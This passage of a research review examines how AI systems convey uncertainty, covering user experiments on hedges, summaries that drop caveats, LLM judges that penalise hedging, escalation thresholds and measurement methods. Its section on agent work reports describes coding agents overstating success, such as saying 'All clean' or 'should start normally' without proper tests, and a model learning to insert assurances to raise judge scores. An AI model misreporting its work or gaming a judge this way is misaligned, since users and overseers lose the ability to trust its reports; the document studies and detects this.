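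The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few participants. The team also removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably made people look like better learners than they are. Real users rarely get such immediate feedback, so they would learn much more slowly from both good and bad hedges.

### Marks on words, on steps and on whole answers

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested marking doubt at different levels of detail, with 192 participants split evenly into four groups of 48. They were US adults who had used language models and did not work in medicine, and most had a degree. The experiment used hard medical questions and prepared answers from GPT-4o mini. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

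One group saw no uncertainty marks. Another saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the answer with individual words highlighted in red, darker for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

| Uncertainty marked on | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct final answers |
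|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Steps of the argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Marking individual words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, the only significant change in agreement. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points on right answers and about as much on wrong ones, so the marks made people more likely to accept answers but no better at spotting errors. None of the displays detectably changed accuracy.

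The researchers suggest that when a few words are marked red, the rest of the text may look safe by comparison. A word's probability also measures how predictable it was as the next word, not whether the claim is true. In the advice on quastrolin, "typically" could be red because "usually" would have fitted equally well, while a wrong "40" stayed white. A carer who relied on the colours to find errors would check the wrong word. Some participants found the marks useful for directing their attention, but others called them "visual noise".

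The diagram had no detectable effect on agreement, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked a link in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. They were also more likely to say they had based their decision on the AI system. One said they hadn't checked because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

The researchers see a risk that such displays replace independent checks, and people did search the web less when they had the diagram. It is less clear whether this did any harm. People with the diagram searched for 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones. The group without marks searched for 34% of answers overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong ones. The searches that people gave up may therefore have been mostly for answers that were already right, and the two groups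 were about equally accurate. But the questions were so hard that searching may not have helped much. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but still got half of the questions wrong.

The size of the drop in link clicks is also uncertain. A separate analysis of the diagram group gives rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average to 32%. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of how it was shown. The percentages in the diagram came from asking the model, while the colours came from word probabilities, and only the diagram rearranged the answer into arguments. A diagram with no percentages might have reduced checking just as much.

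### Offering a check and making one

A developer might try to get users to check answers again by asking them to or by adding a button that checks for them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested both options in a preregistered experiment. McVerry (2026) reports for Penn State in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that 477 people believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose one question from a set, received a wrong answer in a more or less conversational style, and rated its credibility. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

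The experiment also varied what came with the answer. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could ignore the button, while others had to click it before going on. The remaining participants had neither the icon nor the button. The icon did not reduce trust in the system, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button. When the check was optional, nearly half used it.

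People who made the check were also less likely to accept the false claims. When the button was optional, people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to click it, so those results can't show how much of the difference the check caused. The required button avoids that problem, but McVerry doesn't give separate results for it. Every answer was wrong, so lower trust was always the right response, and the experiment can't show whether the check would also have lowered trust in right answers.

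Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, also found that cues to verify did not make people more likely to check answers from AI search engines, and could even lead people to scrutinize them less critically. Their conjoint experiment varied several features of a case at once to estimate the influence of each. People were more likely to verify an answer when they doubted it and less likely to when its sources seemed highly credible. This suggests that "please verify" will do little to make the carer check the 40 mg figure unless the answer also gives a reason to doubt it.

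### Giving up on "I don't know"

Sometimes the best response to a doubtful answer is to leave the question open. Most of the experiments above made participants choose between two answers, so they can't show whether people would leave it open if they could. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro let people decline to answer in five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Four were preregistered, and one of the five directly replicated another.

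The researchers designed the questions so that the AI advice would be wrong. Many people would have to guess the answers too, such as the colour of a team's uniform in the film *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants chose "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with access to AI advice, according to ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*. With the advice, their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. They rarely chose "I don't know" whether they asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen.

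If the accuracy figures are shares of all the questions, people without AI gave 29 wrong answers per hundred questions and people with AI gave 88. This rise is weak evidence about AI advice in general, because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. The same willingness to follow AI advice would have raised accuracy on questions that AI systems usually get right. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more likely to apply elsewhere, since the participants could not tell in advance that the AI's answers were wrong.

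Carelessness explains only part of the effect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that when researchers rewarded accuracy and penalized errors in one version, "I don't know" answers rose from 3% to 8% and accuracy rose from 9% to 16%. Both remained far below the levels without AI. People apparently believed the advice, or at least thought following it was better than admitting ignorance.

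These experiments tested the effect of access to advice, not of hedging, so they can't show whether "I'm not sure" would have brought back the missing "I don't know" answers. They do show how much a hedge would have to achieve. A carer with no AI system might admit to not knowing the limit and ring someone who does. Once "40 mg" is on the screen, the hedge has to persuade the carer that they still don't know the limit. The first experiment by Zhou and colleagues offers some hope, since people readily set hedged answers aside when "look it up later" was one of only two options, though they had not yet seen the answers.

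### Hedged answers in real conversations

In everyday use, people choose their own questions and usually care about the answers. Biswas and Lin searched for words of doubt in conversations that users had published or agreed to share, which show some of their reactions. The analysis covers 368,644 cases in which an AI system made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it.

A language model labelled each reply "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", "challenging" if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" otherwise. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. Biswas and Lin compared the replies to hedged and unhedged answers, controlling for the topic, the AI model, the length of the answer and its position in the conversation.

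Users questioned hedged answers slightly more often than other answers. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. For example, if 20 users asked for support and 20 disputed the answer for every 100 who accepted an unhedged one, then about 22 would ask for support and 21 would dispute it for every 100 who accepted a hedged one. With so much data, these small differences are statistically reliable, but they would hardly change how often a typical user questions an answer.

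The pattern was clearer in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where the ratio of checking to accepting was 8% higher after a hedged answer and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 14% lower. Someone fixing a computer may naturally respond to "this may be the driver" with a diagnostic question. They can also often test the advice within minutes, which makes the hedge easy to act on.

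How much users scrutinised answers depended more on the conversation than on the wording. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. The opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation also predicted scrutiny better than features of the answer did, though neither set predicted it well (average AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.55). Some people, or some tasks, seem to lead to far more questioning than a hedge can add.

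As with disclaimers, the comparison doesn't show that hedges caused the small increase, since systems may hedge more on answers that people would question anyway. Searching for words of doubt also picks up polite or empty uses of "may", which could hide a stronger reaction to hedges that express real doubt. The model's sorting of replies has had only a limited check. One person reviewed 200 replies in each category and agreed with the model on 89% of those labelled checking and 92% of those labelled challenging. Nobody knows how many such replies the model missed.

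Transcripts are least informative about the most important behaviour, checking an answer outside the chat. A carer who reads a hedge, closes the chat and opens the leaflet leaves no reply, so the analysis excludes that exchange. If the carer looks up the dose and then returns to ask about side effects, the analysis counts the answer as accepted. It counts asking "Are you sure?" as checking, although the user is asking the same system that may have made the mistake. Users often had nothing better to consult within the chat, because only 1.5% of the recorded answers contained a link or other source they could open.

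The records also don't show which answers were right. If a hedged answer was correct, the user may have made a good decision by accepting it, since disputing it may have meant replacing the right dose with a wrong one. Biswas and Lin can therefore show that hedges rarely lead to visible questioning, but not whether users rely on hedged answers too much.

### When a hedge improves the decision

The results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when hedging an answer pays. As before, *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of correct decisions by 8.4 percentage points when the answer was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the answer was right. The average change in correct decisions, in percentage points, is then

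8.4 × *p* − 3.0 × (1 − *p*)

This is positive when *p* is above about 26%. For the general hedge, the figures are 15.2 and 11.7, and *p* must be above about 43%. If an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, like the 40 mg figure, "I'm not sure" would help slightly and "It's not clear" would do slightly more harm than good. If the chance is 5%, as it might be for the advice about food, "I'm not sure" would reduce the number of correct decisions by 2.4 per hundred and "It's not clear" would reduce it by 10.4.

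The exact thresholds are not very reliable, because they come from unplanned comparisons with wide margins of error. People might also react differently to hedges from a system that is usually right. If the first-person group is compared with the group that saw no hedges, it shows almost no loss on right answers, which would make the threshold much lower. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although accepting a wrong dose is usually worse than rejecting a right one and checking the leaflet. Still, the calculation shows why a hedge can improve decisions in an experiment where half of the answers are wrong but worsen them in a product where one in twenty is wrong.

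Like a broad disclaimer, a hedge helps more when the reader has another way to check the answer. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and people with no AI system correctly answered 65% of the questions that the system got wrong. Without such a source, a hedge can only lead the reader to guess differently or hold back. Holding back can be valuable if the decision can wait, but a carer who has to give a dose tonight still needs to know how much to give.

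Hedges are most likely to lower trust without improving decisions when readers apply them to the whole system rather than to a single answer. One participant in the first-person group found the system "very non-committal" and felt unable to trust it. Readers who react this way will use fewer of its right answers as well as fewer of its wrong ones, unless they check them. Confident errors can have the same result, as they did with Marvin, because people learn that the system's wording doesn't show whether an answer is right.

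People can skip checking an answer when the display of uncertainty looks like the result of a check. The diagram of arguments seems to have made people feel they had examined the answer, though everything in it came from the same model that gave the answer. Interviews by Warren and colleagues showed that percentages can create the same impression. A plain "I'm not sure" gives less information but is harder to mistake for verification.

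Researchers know much less about escalation, because experiments rarely record whether people consult another person after reading a hedge. Kim and colleagues let participants use any source but asked only about the AI answer, its links and web searches. The carer's best choice may be to ring a pharmacist, who can ask how severe the kidney impairment is. To test whether a hedge makes that call more likely, researchers would need to give participants access to an expert and count how often they consult the expert.

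## What happens to a warning when an answer is passed on

So far the carer has read the system's own words. In many workplaces, the person who decides reads someone else's version of them. In this constructed example, a care home asks an AI system for a report on its residents' medicines, a second model condenses the report to one page, and the manager reads only that page. The report contains this sentence:

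> For reduced kidney function, the quastrolin limit is probably 40 mg a day, but sources disagree on the cutoff for severe impairment.

The summary may drop the doubt and give "40 mg a day for reduced kidney function". It may strengthen the claim to "The report confirms a limit of 40 mg a day for all kidney patients", which presents a best guess as a finding. Or it may separate the doubt from the figure it applies to, as in "The limit is 80 mg a day, or 40 mg for reduced kidney function. Some figures in the report are uncertain." The manager then can't tell which figure is uncertain. The first model stated its doubt clearly, so testing that model alone would not reveal these problems.

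### Reports that go further than their sources

Doubt can also disappear earlier, when the first model turns its sources into conclusions. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion, they collected passages from the cited documents that supported it and passages that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence, from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially misleading.

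On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The scores are rough, because when the scoring model gave a conclusion 3 or more, a human annotator did the same only 62% of the time.

Part of the problem is that the systems seldom open the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, so they mostly worked from search results, whose extracts can leave out the qualifications. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* found that, in some fields, one model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than it usually did from the discussion section.

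Singha Roy and colleagues then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instruction helped much less.

### Summaries that lose limits and hedges

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied how language models summarize a single text. Ten models, the newest from early 2025, wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

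For example, one abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, which omits the 26-week time frame and adds a claim about safety.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20% of the expert summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 55% of the AI summaries would have. The models differed widely. For abstracts, the odds were 39 times as high in Llama 3.3 70B's summaries as in the originals, while summaries by Claude models showed no detectable difference from the originals.

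These results concern the breadth of claims, and the broader claims often kept hedges such as "may". A change from past to present tense also counted as broadening, although many readers would hardly notice it. Nobody seems to have repeated this work directly on newer models, but *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in certainty itself. Models rewrote sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. The table gives the share of sentences whose certainty changed for three of the larger models.

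| Model | Science as news: more certain | Science as news: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

GPT-5.4 weakened news claims more often than it strengthened them, so models don't always overstate. Weakening a claim can also waste effort, by leading the manager to check a limit that is well established. The least certain sentences matter most for warnings. In a wider test of five smaller models on sentences from scientific papers, four raised the certainty of between 50% and 75% of the least certain ones. People agree only loosely about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so some of these changes may be too slight for a reader to notice.

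Repeated rewriting can remove more of the uncertainty. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one rewrite and 40% after five. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Each model was rewriting its own output, whereas the care home's chain involves two models and a different task.

Belem and colleagues also tested whole scientific abstracts. Among the claims they could match between source and output, certainty rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell, depending on the model. They treat this as initial evidence because they had not checked the matching method against human judgments. The comparison would also miss any caveat that a summary left out, because the output would contain nothing to match it with.

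Prompts and settings offer only partial protection. When models were told to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, around 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed the certainty, though increases and decreases became about equally common. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. They recommend setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero because this reduced broad conclusions. In the experiments by Belem and colleagues, however, a temperature of zero produced more changes in certainty, mostly increases.

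### AI judges that mark down hedges

In some chains, a language model also grades answers before anyone sees them. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024; NAACL 2025), Lee and colleagues tested whether hedges affect these grades. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions and made versions that expressed certainty, doubt or neither. Each judge model received a reference answer and only had to mark the response right or wrong.

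GPT-4o marked 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers as correct when they had no added phrase, but only 73.7% when they had a hedge. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more answers with hedges than without, so not every model had this bias. On a smaller sample, people graded 87.3% of answers correctly without hedges and 87.0% with them.

These judges were given the correct answer, so they had no need to take a hedge as a sign of error, as a judge without it might reasonably do. In a further test, Llama 3 70B chose between responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. Some penalty is fair, because a needless hedge makes a right answer less useful, but it should not be large enough to make the weaker model win.

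Many systems write several drafts and show the user the one with the highest score. Suppose two drafts give 40 mg and only one mentions the disagreement between sources. A judge with this bias would choose the draft without the warning, and the manager would never learn that the system had written one. If a developer trains a model on such scores, the model learns to leave such warnings out of its drafts, much as it does when a reward model penalises hedges.

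Judges can also reward reassurance. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which a model trained to predict the output of software tools learned to insert assurances of success. Its scores from the judge rose, but its predictions were no more accurate.

All five judges Lee and colleagues tested date from 2023 or 2024, and larger ones were generally less affected by hedges, so current judges may do better. A developer can check this by having the judge grade the same answers with and without hedges.

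### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An organisation can also escalate doubtful answers automatically. It usually sets a threshold on a confidence score, sends every answer below it to a person and releases the rest. The threshold determines how many answers the person has to review and how many errors still get through.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system answers 1,000 dosing questions a month for a group of care homes and gets 100 wrong. A pharmacist reviews the answers that score below the threshold, and we assume for now that the pharmacist finds every error among them.

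| Threshold | Answers sent to the pharmacist | Errors found | Errors that pass | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 0.70 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 0.85 | 250 | 70 | 30 | 4.0% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 90 | 10 | 2.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 adds 150 reviews and finds 30 more errors, or one for every five added reviews. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 250 reviews and finds 20 more errors, or one for every 12.5. If missing an error is as bad as doing eight extra reviews, only the increase to 0.85 is worthwhile. A reader can weigh effort against loss in the same way to decide when to check an answer.

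Ten wrong answers score 0.95 or higher, so they pass at every threshold in the table. The group can learn how common such errors are only by having someone check a random sample of the released answers. The pharmacist will also miss some errors. With the threshold at 0.85, a pharmacist who finds 80% of the 70 errors sent for review misses 14, so 44 errors reach the care homes instead of 30.

The rule depends mainly on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If every score were 0.05 too low, the group could lower the threshold by 0.05 and send the same answers to the pharmacist. But a model update can shift the scores, so someone has to recheck the threshold after each update.

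*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even a well-calibrated score doesn't determine what to do with a case. For example, an unclear question should go back to the person who asked it rather than to the pharmacist.

Such rules work poorly with free-text hedges. Liu and Cohan found that models use "probably" and "possibly" at nearly the same level of confidence, so a rule can't place a threshold between them. A rule could send every hedged answer to a person, but then the organisation couldn't match the number of cases to the pharmacist's time. It would also miss most errors, because models don't hedge most of their wrong answers. A summariser may also delete the hedge before the rule is applied.

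### What a separate confidence field keeps and loses

A developer can instead store the confidence as a number in a separate field, such as "confidence: 0.70". A model can then rewrite the answer without changing the number, and the organisation can move the threshold whenever the pharmacist has more or less time. The developer can also hide the field from an AI judge so that the number can't lower the answer's grade.

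Many chains of language models have no field for confidence. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes systems in which four language models work in sequence as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer, and each passes only its text to the next. If the researcher reports costs of $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion, the reviewer has neither a confidence score nor the source document to help it spot the error.

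*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a chain turns doubt into apparent certainty. A model may be unsure which of two values is right, but a database field accepts only one, and the filled field looks the same however unsure the model was. In the paper's tests, passing an uncertainty signal along with the output reduced overconfidence at the next stage for every model tested.

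A single number also leaves out much of what the next reader needs. According to *LProp* (2026), a score does not include the alternatives needed to revise the answer later. If the system chose 40 mg over 20 mg, the manager can't learn from "confidence: 0.70" that the alternative was half the dose.

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes another risk, which is that the number can lose its connection to the claim. Suppose the care home's report contains ten figures, nine with a confidence of 0.95 and the 40 mg limit with 0.70. If the system stores only the average, the report scores 0.925 and passes a threshold of 0.85, although the 40 mg figure alone would have gone to the pharmacist. Keeping a score, a reason and the main alternative with each claim would avoid this, but every program in the chain would have to preserve them.

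Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal state, which could preserve more of the original uncertainty than a number or a written explanation. They acknowledge that this makes the signal harder to interpret. It might prompt the next model to check something, but the manager would still need the uncertainty explained in words.

### What agents say about their own work

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as changing a program and testing the result, and then report what they did. Users seldom follow each step, so the agent has to report any untested step or doubtful result for them to know about it.

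Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the agent's records, and another verified the labels. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. The count excludes reports that only left out an untested step, so the study can't show how often agents disclose such steps.

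In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user it "should start normally". When the user tried it, it hung. "Should" expressed some doubt, but the user needed to know that the agent had never tested the plugin with the real program. Another agent reported "All clean" after a formatting check, although the output it had kept showed only that the check had run on 236 files.

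When a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). If nobody notices a false claim, another agent may continue the work from the same report and build on that claim.

An accurate report can also give users false confidence. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents developed software in stages, and hidden tests checked each stage. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. In matched comparisons, the hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% when the agent's final tests passed and 47.9% when they failed. Users may therefore learn little from "all tests pass", even when it is true, unless the report also describes what the tests covered.

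*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It tested 14 agent set-ups on tasks with a shortcut that looked like finished work. Over 12 runs, most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The tasks were small, with a one-line instruction, and the count covers only one kind of false report. Agents that seldom pass off an obvious shortcut as finished work may still, at the end of a long session, claim more than they have established.

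Checking a report against the agent's records is one way to find unsupported claims without relying on the agent's wording. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra does this, guided by the kinds of error they had found. It flagged 87% of the unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they asked the same model to look for such claims without this guidance, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. An organisation could send flagged reports to a person, much as it does with low confidence scores. But the researchers scored the detector against their own labels, and it can only find problems that show up in the records.

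## How to measure whether uncertainty was communicated

Researchers have five ways to measure whether a system has communicated its uncertainty. They can check whether the text contains hedges, estimate how confident it sounds, compare that with the model's confidence, ask readers how likely a claim is to be wrong, or record what readers decide and what they lose as a result. The methods later in this list take more work, but they come closer to measuring what users need.

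An answer can pass the first test and fail the last. Suppose the system's confidence in the 40 mg limit is 70%, the leaflet gives 20 mg, and the system writes:

> Quastrolin is generally well tolerated, though it may cause drowsiness. While most adults can take 80 mg a day, the limit with reduced kidney function may be 40 mg. It should be noted that needs vary between patients.

Suppose also that 100 carers read this answer and another 100 read it without the hedges. All the results in the table are invented.

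| Measurement | Data needed | Result for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of hedges | The text | Several hedges |
| Expressed confidence | People's ratings of the wording | "May be 40 mg" sounds 60% sure |
| Faithfulness | Those ratings and the model's confidence | 60% against 70%, a small gap |
| Reader's estimate | Probabilities that readers give | An 11% chance that the limit is wrong, against 10% without hedges |
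| Reader's decision | Choices and what they cost | 12 of 100 open the leaflet, with or without hedges |

"May be 40 mg" conveys real doubt when someone rates the phrase alone, but these carers read it between remarks about drowsiness and about patients in general, and took it as routine caution. A developer who measured only faithfulness would have reported a success, even though 88 of 100 carers in both groups relied on a limit twice as high as the one in the leaflet.

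### Counting hedges

Checking whether an answer expresses uncertainty requires only its text. Biswas and Lin searched for words of doubt, while Sadi and colleagues had people code the wording. A language model can also do the coding. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of how easily models change their verdicts when grading text, includes a prompt for rating hedging in answers to political questions.

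The prompt defines hedging as opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, and its examples include "one limitation" and "it should be noted". One version calls for a yes-or-no verdict, and another for a rating from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (so much hedging that the position is hard to find).

This definition suits political answers, which are rated for how firmly they favour one side. In advice on quastrolin, it would group together statements that call for different responses. "People on dialysis are the exception and must not take it" is a caveat, but the system may be certain of it. "Some specialists consider the limit too strict" reports an opposing view. The carer learns that the figure itself could be wrong only from "I may have the wrong limit". A rater could label any of these "hedged". A higher rating also doesn't mean a better warning, since an answer with one precise sentence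 about the doubtful figure might score 2 and an answer that qualifies everything might score 5.

The labels are at least repeatable. When nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the same answers repeatedly, their yes-or-no verdicts on hedging changed in only 0.1% of cases. But asking the models whether they were sure changed 11.9% of the verdicts, and claiming that three reviewers disagreed changed 54.0%. The political answers had no agreed correct labels, so the experiment can't show whether the first verdicts were better than the later ones. A team that doubts a hedging score therefore can't check it by challenging the model that gave it.

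The format of the question also affects the result. When judges were challenged with arguments against their first verdict, 87.5% of their changes on the yes-or-no version went towards "hedged", while 72% of those on the five-point version went towards less hedging. This is probably because the judges had often called an answer unhedged on the yes-or-no version but given it a fairly high hedging score on the five-point version.

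Counting hedges and caveats works best for finding answers that have none. Such answers can't have told the reader about a doubt, so a count is enough to identify the unhedged errors that Sadi and colleagues found. When an answer does contain hedges, a count is of little use because it doesn't show what they apply to or how much doubt they convey.

### Turning wording into a number

To measure how confident an answer sounds, Tao and colleagues began by collecting people's ratings. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write answers to 200 SimpleQA questions at five levels of confidence, with ten wordings at each level. They drew 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 sentences, and five crowdworkers rated the confidence of each one from 0 to 100.

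The team removed ratings it considered unreliable. Each survey contained five sentences that experts had already rated, and the team rejected the whole survey if the worker's scores for these were too far from the experts'. It then picked out workers who followed the instructions closely, for example by always giving 0 to a refusal to answer. From their scores, it calculated an average and a standard deviation for each of the five levels, and it kept only the ratings, from any worker, within one standard deviation of the average. The 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings made up the test set, and each sentence's score was its mean rating.

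The researchers also trained a small language model to predict the score from the sentence. It made smaller errors than GPT-5 and could score a full set of SimpleQA answers in about a second on a local machine. The earlier scoring method, run on GPT-5, took more than ten minutes and cost about $3.

The filtering probably makes the small model look more accurate than it would be with ordinary readers. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, about a quarter, were kept. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others must have come from people who understood a phrase differently, as real users do. The accepted range also depended on how much confidence the writing model's sentence was intended to convey. If most people read a sentence as very sure when it was intended to sound moderately sure, the filter would have removed their ratings, and the sentence would have dropped out or kept a score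 near the intended level.

Consistent with this concern, a version of the small model trained only on the intended levels had a typical error of only about 9 points out of 100, compared with 7 for the version trained on people's ratings. The filter may have pulled the human scores towards the intended levels, or people may simply have understood most sentences as intended. Either way, the method estimates how sure one sentence sounds to an attentive reader. It can't measure how much readers disagree, or how they understand the sentence when other hedges surround it.

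Once researchers have assigned a number to the wording, they can compare that number with the model's confidence, as Yona and colleagues do in their faithfulness score. A large gap shows that the problem is in the wording, not the model's knowledge, so a developer knows what to fix. But the score doesn't involve a reader, so it would stay the same if "the 40 mg figure has a 3 in 10 chance of being wrong" were moved from the first line of a two-page answer to the last.

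Researchers can also measure calibration, which is how closely a system's expressed confidence matches how often it is right. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that calibration alone is not enough, because it depends on the choice of test questions and incoherent estimates can pass. A system that always says "70% sure" is calibrated if it gets 70% of the test questions right, but overconfident on a harder set. It might also give 70% to a limit of 40 mg in one answer and 70% to a limit of 20 mg in another, although the probabilities of conflicting answers can't add up to more than 100%. Matta and colleagues found that widely used confidence estimates violate their conditions for coherent beliefs while appearing well calibrated.

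### What the reader comes to believe

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a system's calibration by the forecasts its readers make. Someone asks for a long text *z*, such as a page about quastrolin. Later they face a related question *x*, such as what the limit is for severe impairment, which has a correct answer *y*. After reading the text, they assign a probability to each possible answer, and *f*(*x*, *z*) is their forecast.

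The system is linguistically calibrated for this reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. The simplest version considers only the answer that the reader thinks most likely. For every probability β that the reader might give it,

P(the reader's top answer is right | the reader gives it probability β) = β

This is ordinary calibration, applied to the reader instead of the system. A stricter version requires the whole forecast to be calibrated. Whenever readers put 60% on one answer, 30% on a second and 10% on a third, those answers should be right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

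Under this definition, the same page could be calibrated for pharmacists, who know where severe impairment begins, and badly calibrated for carers. The system can also use percentages, words or a list of alternatives, as long as readers' estimates match the facts.

For training, Band and colleagues used a reward based on the reader's forecast:

*R* = log *f*(*x*, *z*)ᵧ

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. On average, it is highest when the reader's belief equals the true probability. Suppose 40 mg has a 70% chance of being the right limit and 20 mg has the other 30%. A text that leaves the reader 70% sure of 40 mg averages 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3, or −0.61. A vague text that leaves the reader 50% sure averages −0.69. A confident text that leaves the reader 99% sure averages −1.39, because 30% of the time the reader gave the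 right answer only a 1% chance.

The team trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, in two stages:

1. The model wrote eight paragraphs in response to each request. Claude 2 merged them into one paragraph, with statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared, and the researchers trained the model to write such paragraphs directly.
2. The model wrote new paragraphs on subjects from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and received the reward above. The training used 40,000 questions, too many for people to read the results, so two other models acted as the reader. One listed the answers that a paragraph offered to the question, and the other estimated how likely the paragraph made each answer.

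The two reading models had learned from forecasts by Claude 2, which simulated a reader. The researchers then compared the finished model with a version of Llama 2 7B they had trained for accuracy but not to express confidence. The table shows the calibration error of readers' forecasts, where lower is better.

| Test | Reader | Trained for accuracy | Trained for linguistic calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
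| TriviaQA | People | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| TriviaQA | Simulated | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| Science exam questions | Simulated | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | Simulated | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | Simulated | 0.601 | 0.266 |

The two models were about equally accurate on the question sets, so better knowledge can't explain the improvement there. The biographies are less clear-cut, because 47% of the calibrated model's claims were correct, compared with 40% of the other model's. Band and colleagues attribute this difference to the calibrated model making more claims that were correct but less precise. The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training set, although the error on biomedical questions was still large, at 0.342. Simply asking GPT-4 to state its uncertainty as probabilities barely reduced the simulated reader's error on TriviaQA, from 0.220 to 0.212.

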